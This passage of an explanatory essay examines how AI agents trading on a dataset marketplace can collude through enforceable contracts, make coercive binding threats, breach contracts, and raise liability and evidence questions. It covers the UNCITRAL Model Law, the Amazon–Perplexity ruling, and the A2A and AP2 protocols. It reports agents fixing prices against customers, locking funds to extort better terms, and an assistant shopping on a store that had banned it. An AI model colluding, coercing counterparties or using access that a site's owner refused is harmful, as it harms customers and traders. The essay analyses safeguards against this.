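Contracts can make the problem worse, because they can enforce a deal between cartel members as well as one between honest traders. CoopEval, by Tewolde and colleagues, explains the traveller's dilemma with a story about two sellers who set prices, in which the lower-priced seller wins more of the market. "Cooperation" in this game means that both sellers keep their prices as high as possible. Contracts raised the score from 0.06 to 0.71, but the score does not count losses to customers, who are not players.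 The agents saw only numbers and had no reason to think of customers.

The same thing could happen in the dataset marketplace. Suppose two sellers can each clean a dataset for 60 euros, and a buyer would pay up to 150. If both quote 140 euros and each wins half the orders, each earns an average of 40 euros per order. A seller that quotes 130 wins every order and earns 70, so the high price is hard to maintain. Now suppose they sign a contract that makes either seller pay the other 50 euros for quoting less than 140. A seller that quotes 130 then earns only 20 euros, so both keep the price at 140. Without the contract, competition might have brought the price down to little more than 60.

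Like a legitimate contract, this one needs reliable collection. If the sellers can collect the 50 euros less than 60% of the time, undercutting becomes profitable again. Courts have traditionally helped customers by refusing to enforce price-fixing agreements, which leaves cartel members free to cheat one another. A smart contract would collect the payment regardless of its purpose.

A marketplace could refuse to enforce any contract that penalises a seller for the price it charges a third party. But sellers could disguise the penalty as a fee for something else, or sign the contract on a blockchain that the marketplace does not control. The marketplace would then have to watch the market for signs of collusion, as the monitoring program did in the Cournot study. CoopEval's impact statement warns that its results could help agents collude. Tewolde says work is ongoing on whether an arrangement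 can support useful cooperation without also supporting harmful collusion.

### Binding threats

An agent can also use a binding commitment to threaten someone. Suppose the seller has already cleaned a dataset but has not yet agreed on a price. The buyer offers 100 euros. The seller wants 140, but the buyer can ignore that demand because the seller would rather take 100 euros than not sell. The seller's agent then locks 150 euros in a smart contract that destroys the money if the dataset is sold for less than 140. Accepting 100 euros would now leave the seller 50 euros worse off than not selling. The buyer knows this and pays 140, which still leaves it 10 euros better off than not buying.

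The buyer's agent could do the same thing first by locking money that it loses if it pays more than 70 euros. Each side therefore has a reason to commit before it knows what the other has done. If both do, neither can accept the other's terms. The seller has wasted 60 euros on cleaning, and the buyer goes without a dataset worth 150 euros.

An institution cannot ban all threats, because its own sanctions are threats. The seller delivers on time partly because it would otherwise lose its deposit. Cooperation in CoopEval also depends on threats, because a good mediator defects on behalf of an agent whose partner refuses to delegate. These threats are meant to hold agents to terms that both sides can accept, whereas the seller's 150-euro lock is meant to get better terms than the buyer would otherwise agree to.

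CoopEval's contracts avoid this problem because they take effect only when every agent has signed. A marketplace could similarly refuse to enforce a penalty unless everyone it is meant to influence has accepted it. It would then enforce the seller's deposit, since the buyer wants it, but not the 150-euro lock, although the seller could still set up the lock outside the marketplace. Requiring consent also gives less protection to a buyer that urgently needs the data and has only one seller to choose from, because its agent may sign whatever the seller proposes.

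## Who answers for a breach when the agents belong to different companies?

If an agent breaks a contract, the company that used it is usually liable to the other party. It is less certain whether that company can pass the loss on to the agent's supplier, and whether anyone can prove what went wrong.

Suppose the seller rents its agent from a software service, which built the agent on another developer's model. The agent sends the buyer a dataset full of duplicates. The marketplace refunds the buyer's 100 euros and gives the buyer the seller's 20-euro deposit. But a replacement dataset costs 130 euros, and the delay costs the buyer another 500, so the buyer is 510 euros worse off than if the first dataset had been good.

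| Who might pay | Why | What could stop the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | It promised the buyer a clean file | The contract may exclude losses from delay; the seller may have no money |
| Service that rents out the agent | Its software failed | It has a contract with the seller but not with the buyer, and may have capped its liability |
| Model's developer | The model may have caused the error | The buyer has no contract with it and would have to prove the cause |
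| Marketplace | It may have promised to check files | Its rules may exclude liability |

The buyer would normally claim against the seller first. A seller that has to pay can try to recover the money from the service, which can try to recover it from the developer. Each claim depends on a separate contract. If the service's terms cap its liability at one month's fee of 40 euros, the seller bears the other 470 euros, even if the rented agent was entirely at fault.

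Several of these companies may have a reasonable defence. Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* describes a typical dispute, in which the platform argues that the agent stayed within its settings and the principal insists that it never meant to authorise the purchase. According to the article, many such cases are likely to depend on who has the better evidence.

### What contract law attributes to a company

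The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025) is a set of rules that countries can adopt as their own. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, approved the text in 2024, but it has no force in a country until that country enacts it.

Under the Model Law, a contract is not invalid just because no person reviewed it or because its terms consist of computer code. If the parties have agreed how to attribute automated actions, for example by accepting a marketplace's rules, their agreement applies. Otherwise, the law attributes an action to whoever uses the system to carry it out.

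The guide to the Model Law lists facts that help identify this user, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The seller in the example chose what to sell and would have received the money. A court would therefore probably attribute the sale to the seller, even though the agent ran on the service's computers.

Attribution identifies the company behind an action, but national law determines whether that company broke the contract and how much it owes. Under the Model Law, however, a company cannot escape its legal duties merely because it used an automated system, so the seller could not excuse the duplicates by blaming its agent. The Model Law does not cover the seller's claim against the service, which depends on the contract between them and on national law.

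### Mistakes the other side should notice

A company also has to answer for actions of its agent that it did not expect. UNCITRAL offers countries an optional exception. Under it, the other side cannot rely on an action if the agent's company could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it.

If the buyer's agent offers 10,000 euros for a dataset that normally costs 100, the seller should suspect an error, so under the exception it could not hold the buyer to that price. If the same fault makes the agent offer 140 euros, the seller has no reason to suspect one, and the buyer has to pay. The exception would not help the procurement agent in Reid and colleagues' example either, because the hardware seller could not have known that the buyer had lowered its agent's spending limit.

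This test is harder to apply when nobody at the seller reads the offer. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule about what a company knows or intends when its software acts. One suggestion was to look at how the company had programmed the system and the circumstances in which the system was put into operation. The commission left the question to judges. A judge might hold it against the seller that it had set its agent to accept any price above 100 euros, however high.

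Companies can also settle these questions in their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains clauses for two companies that trade regularly or for a marketplace and its users. The European Law Institute, which is developing the clauses with UNCITRAL, has not yet approved the draft.

The clauses let the parties define an "unexpected outcome" and choose its consequences. Under one option, the agent's company does not have to honour such an outcome. Under another, it must honour the outcome unless it objects promptly. Under a third, it can object but must still honour the outcome unless the other side agrees to release it.

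A company could abuse the first option. Under one of the draft's definitions, an unexpected outcome includes any action that departs from the settings the agent's user chose in accordance with the contract. The seller cannot see those settings, so a buyer could copy the file and then produce a false record of a 90-euro limit. A duty to object promptly would give the buyer less time to do this. A signed record of the limit, made before the order, would show that the later one was false.

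The draft also lets the parties agree on which agents they may use. In its strictest version, a company that uses any other agent must accept the consequences of that agent's actions, compensate the other side for its losses and give up the right to argue that the outcome was unexpected. A seller that secretly replaced an approved agent with a cheaper one would carry the whole risk, provided the buyer could prove the switch.

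### Court rulings and payment rules

In August 2026 a US appeals court ruled on the related question of whether a marketplace can use computer-crime law to keep an agent out. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed to use the store. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued, partly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers.

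In March 2026 a district court issued a preliminary order against Perplexity. It found that an agent may break the law by entering a user's account on a website that prohibits agents, even with the user's permission (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, 2026). The appeals court overturned the order because the Act "contemplates access by a person" (quoted in Ballard Spahr, 2026), and it concluded that Perplexity was not accessing Amazon's computers through the assistant.

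This reasoning resembles UNCITRAL's view that automated systems are tools without a will of their own. But the ruling gives little guidance on who would pay for a bad dataset. According to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction Perplexity*, the court limited its decision to the facts before it and set no broader principle on liability for agents. The decision still suggests that the dataset marketplace should not rely on this Act alone to keep out agents it has not approved.

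US payment law gives clearer answers about disputes between a payer and its bank. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* explains that a company and its bank can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows that procedure in good faith, the company is generally responsible for the payment, even if the company never authorised it. If an American buyer's agent mistakenly paid 1,000 dollars for the dataset and the bank had followed the procedure, the bank would normally owe the buyer nothing.

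Consumers who pay by credit card have more protection. They can dispute a purchase that never arrived or was not what they agreed to buy, and in practice the merchant usually bears the loss. These rules do not settle whether the company that provides an agent must reimburse its user when the agent exceeds its authority.

Some banks plan to treat customers who authorise an agent as if they had lent their card to a relative or friend, according to Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up*. American Express, by contrast, has promised to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents, The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce* reports. The promise gives the company a financial reason to be careful about which agents it registers.

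Mint also reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, has placed autonomous payment agents in the highest risk tier of a framework for bank examiners.

### Tying an agent to a legal person

The buyer can claim its 510 euros only if it can find out which company is behind the seller's agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared technical systems outside the agents that would make this possible. One is *identity binding*, in which someone verifies the identity of a person or company and then links it to an agent or a particular action.

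Chan and colleagues compare this to the number plates and registries that connect cars to their drivers. The seller's identity doesn't have to be public, since the marketplace could keep its company registration and address on file and release them only when a buyer makes a claim.

The link has to identify the right copy of the agent, because a service may run the same software for 500 sellers. Chan and colleagues use the term *agent instance* for a copy that serves one user and has its own history, memory and tools. Existing login systems can connect an agent to an account, but sometimes the account is tied only to a pseudonym. Chan and colleagues write that no comparable system exists for dealings between agents.

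A verified identity does not guarantee payment. If the seller is a shell company with 50 euros in the bank, a judgment for 510 euros is worth at most 50. Chan and colleagues mention that an agent could also be linked to another party that accepts some responsibility, such as an insurer. The marketplace could require new companies to have a guarantee from an insurer or a parent company.

Sellers need to be checked in these ways as much as buyers do. Payment executives told Mint that agents had bought goods from fake online stores that never delivered. The article gives no figures. In such cases, even a perfect record of the buyer's instructions would not help the buyer find the seller.

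### What Agent2Agent records

Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents from different vendors exchange messages and work. An early version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* states the goal of letting agents cooperate without access to each other's internal state. The developers finalized version 1.0 in March 2026, and in August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts other agent standards.

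In the dataset order, the seller's agent would publish an *agent card*, a file that describes what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. The buyer's agent would then send a message, and the seller's agent would open a *task* with an identifier, a state and a history. The task's output, called an *artifact*, would be the cleaned file. The seller can sign the card so others can detect changes, but the signature proves little about the company unless the buyer knows whose key made it.

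An A2A task resembles a commitment record, but it has no standard fields for a price, a deadline or a penalty. The agents can put these terms in their messages, though A2A does not enforce them. The seller's agent also reports the task's state, so a task marked as finished is only the seller's own claim that it did the work.

### What a payment mandate proves

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, deals with authority to pay. Version 0.2 of the specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol*, uses signed authorisations called mandates. An *open* mandate sets conditions for a future purchase, while a *closed* mandate approves one particular purchase. If nobody at the buyer is watching on Monday morning, an order could work as follows:

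1. The buyer's agent drafts two open mandates. One describes the dataset it may buy, and the other limits the price to 100 euros.
2. A manager approves both on a *trusted surface*, a screen that no language model controls. The mandates also name the agent's public key.
3. The seller signs a checkout that states the goods and the price.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that checkout with its own key and presents them together with the open ones.
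5. The company that supplies the payment credentials checks the price limit, and the seller checks the conditions on the goods. Ordinary code has to carry out both checks.
6. The seller and its payment processor return signed receipts.

A hash connects the payment to the signed checkout, so nobody can later claim the payment was for a different order. Together, these records are enough to resolve only some complaints.

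| Buyer's complaint | What the records show | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "We never ordered this" | Which key signed the mandates | Whether somebody stole the key |
| "Our limit was 100 euros, but we paid 140" | The approved limit and the signed price | Who refunds the difference if a check failed |
| "The agent chose the wrong dataset" | The conditions the manager approved | Whether the conditions expressed what the buyer wanted |
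| "The file is full of duplicates" | The goods the seller agreed to supply | Whether the file meets that description |

The records may also depend on the company that supplied the agent. AP2 allows a provider on a trusted list to sign the open mandates in place of the user. The evidence of what the user allowed would then come from the company whose agent may have caused the loss.

Another rule forbids an agent to present new open mandates until it has received a rejection of the previous ones. This is meant to stop the agent from using one 100-euro approval for two purchases. A faulty agent might ignore the rule, so the company that supplies the payment credentials should also track which approvals the agent has used.

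### Records that both sides can use

In a dispute, someone has to gather the records. The buyer's bank may have the payment mandate but not the checkout mandate, which the agent and the seller hold. AP2 does not specify how long anyone must keep these records or how a bank can retrieve them automatically.

The seller may not have its own agent's logs, because the service that rents out the agent keeps them. Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?* suggests that companies check whether their contracts give them access to agent logs and records of what the principal intended. Chargebacks911, a company that handles payment disputes, recommends recording the agent's authority when the principal grants it and logging what the agent does throughout the purchase. It sells software for this purpose, but the advice is sensible because AP2's mandates do not show how an agent chose a seller.

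The marketplace's rules can also specify which record counts for each question. For example, the signed mandate could determine the spending limit, and the marketplace's file server records could determine the delivery time. Both companies would then know before the order what evidence to keep.

### Which system does what

A2A and AP2 were designed for different tasks than escrow contracts such as ERC-8183, the Ethereum standard that locks a buyer's payment until an evaluator approves the work. Card networks have added their own rules. Visa, for example, requires providers of agents that make payments to register, verify the user's instructions, apply limits that match those instructions, and keep records.

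| System | Records an obligation | Proves authority | Holds funds | Settles disputes | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | In part, as a task | Authenticates the agent, but does not show what it may spend | No | No | Payment, penalties and remedies |
| AP2 | In part, as a signed checkout | Yes, within the approved conditions | No | No, but it supplies evidence | Quality, refunds and liability |
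| ERC-8183 | Yes, as a job with a price and an expiry time | Does not show what the principal allowed | Yes | One evaluator decides, without appeal | Wrong verdicts and losses above the locked price |
| Card networks | Through transaction records | Through checks by the agent's provider | No | Can reverse some payments | Claims between a user and the agent's provider |

The dataset marketplace could use A2A to arrange the work, AP2 to prove the buyer's authority, and escrow to hold the payment. It would still need its own rules on quality and compensation. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes the protocol as supplying evidence that helps payment networks set liability rules.

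The buyer's remedy also depends on the payment method. AP2's sample programs include card payments, which a consumer can dispute, and x402. In tests by Sun, Xiong and colleagues, buyers using x402 still paid when the service failed. Two consumers with identical AP2 mandates could therefore have different chances of getting their money back.

### How much a marketplace can undo

Chan and colleagues call a mechanism that voids or undoes an agent's action a *rollback*, and they treat the decision to use it as a separate question. UNCITRAL's guide mentions trading platforms that reverse erroneous transactions. Reversal is practical when the platform controls both sides' accounts, but a dataset is harder to take back than money.

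| Stage of the order | What the marketplace can undo |
|---|---|
| The agents have agreed, but work has not begun | It can cancel the order at almost no cost |
| The seller has spent 60 euros on cleaning | It can cancel the order, but somebody has to bear the 60 euros |
| The marketplace holds both the file and the money | It can return both |
| The buyer has the file | It can refund the price and withdraw permission to use the data, but copies may remain |
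| The buyer has passed the data to a customer | It can refund the price, but has no agreement with the customer |

A mistake is therefore easiest to undo while the marketplace still holds both the file and the money. After that, the marketplace can mainly move money between the two companies. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner note that terms on attribution bind only the parties to the contract, so these terms could not make the customer return the data.

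Measures that prevent an agent from overspending can make its purchases harder to reverse. Mint describes single-use virtual cards from the payment company Stripe, each limited to the exact price of a purchase. Some merchants said that these temporary cards made returns difficult to process.

### Fast breaches and slow remedies

An agent can repeat a mistake many times before a person notices it. Suppose a buyer's faulty agent orders the same 100-euro dataset every ten seconds. In an hour it places 360 orders worth 36,000 euros. If the contract requires prompt notice of an unexpected outcome, a manager who discovers the orders the next morning may be too late. A marketplace that allowed the agent only 500 euros of open orders would stop it within a minute.

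Automated arbitration could keep up with the agents, but the evidence for its accuracy is weak. In Sun, Xiong and colleagues' test with helpfulness ratings, even the relatively strong Qwen3.6 Plus misjudged about a third of the answers.

*ADRP* (Stone, 2026) proposes a common message format and a fixed sequence of steps for disputes between agents. It distinguishes a valid cryptographic proof from satisfactory performance of a contract. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* makes a similar distinction, although Stone claims that every earlier design for agent commerce implicitly treated the two as the same. ADRP is an independent submission by one person at SwarmSync.AI and has not become an internet standard.

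The legal basis for automated arbitration is also incomplete. UNCITRAL's Model Law covers an agent that starts a dispute procedure under a contract, but not the whole procedure. A country could therefore enact it and still have no specific rule on whether an automated arbitrator's verdict binds the two companies.

For now, it makes sense to let software take the urgent steps that people can later reverse. The marketplace could freeze disputed payments and pause the agent within seconds, then leave the final decision to a person. The freeze needs a time limit, because a rival could otherwise file a false complaint to tie up a seller's money.

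If human review costs 150 euros, few companies would request it over a single 100-euro dataset. But because all 360 orders from the faulty agent share the same cause, one review could cover them for about 42 cents each. To group the orders, the marketplace must recognise that they came from the same agent instance, even if the agent placed them through several accounts.
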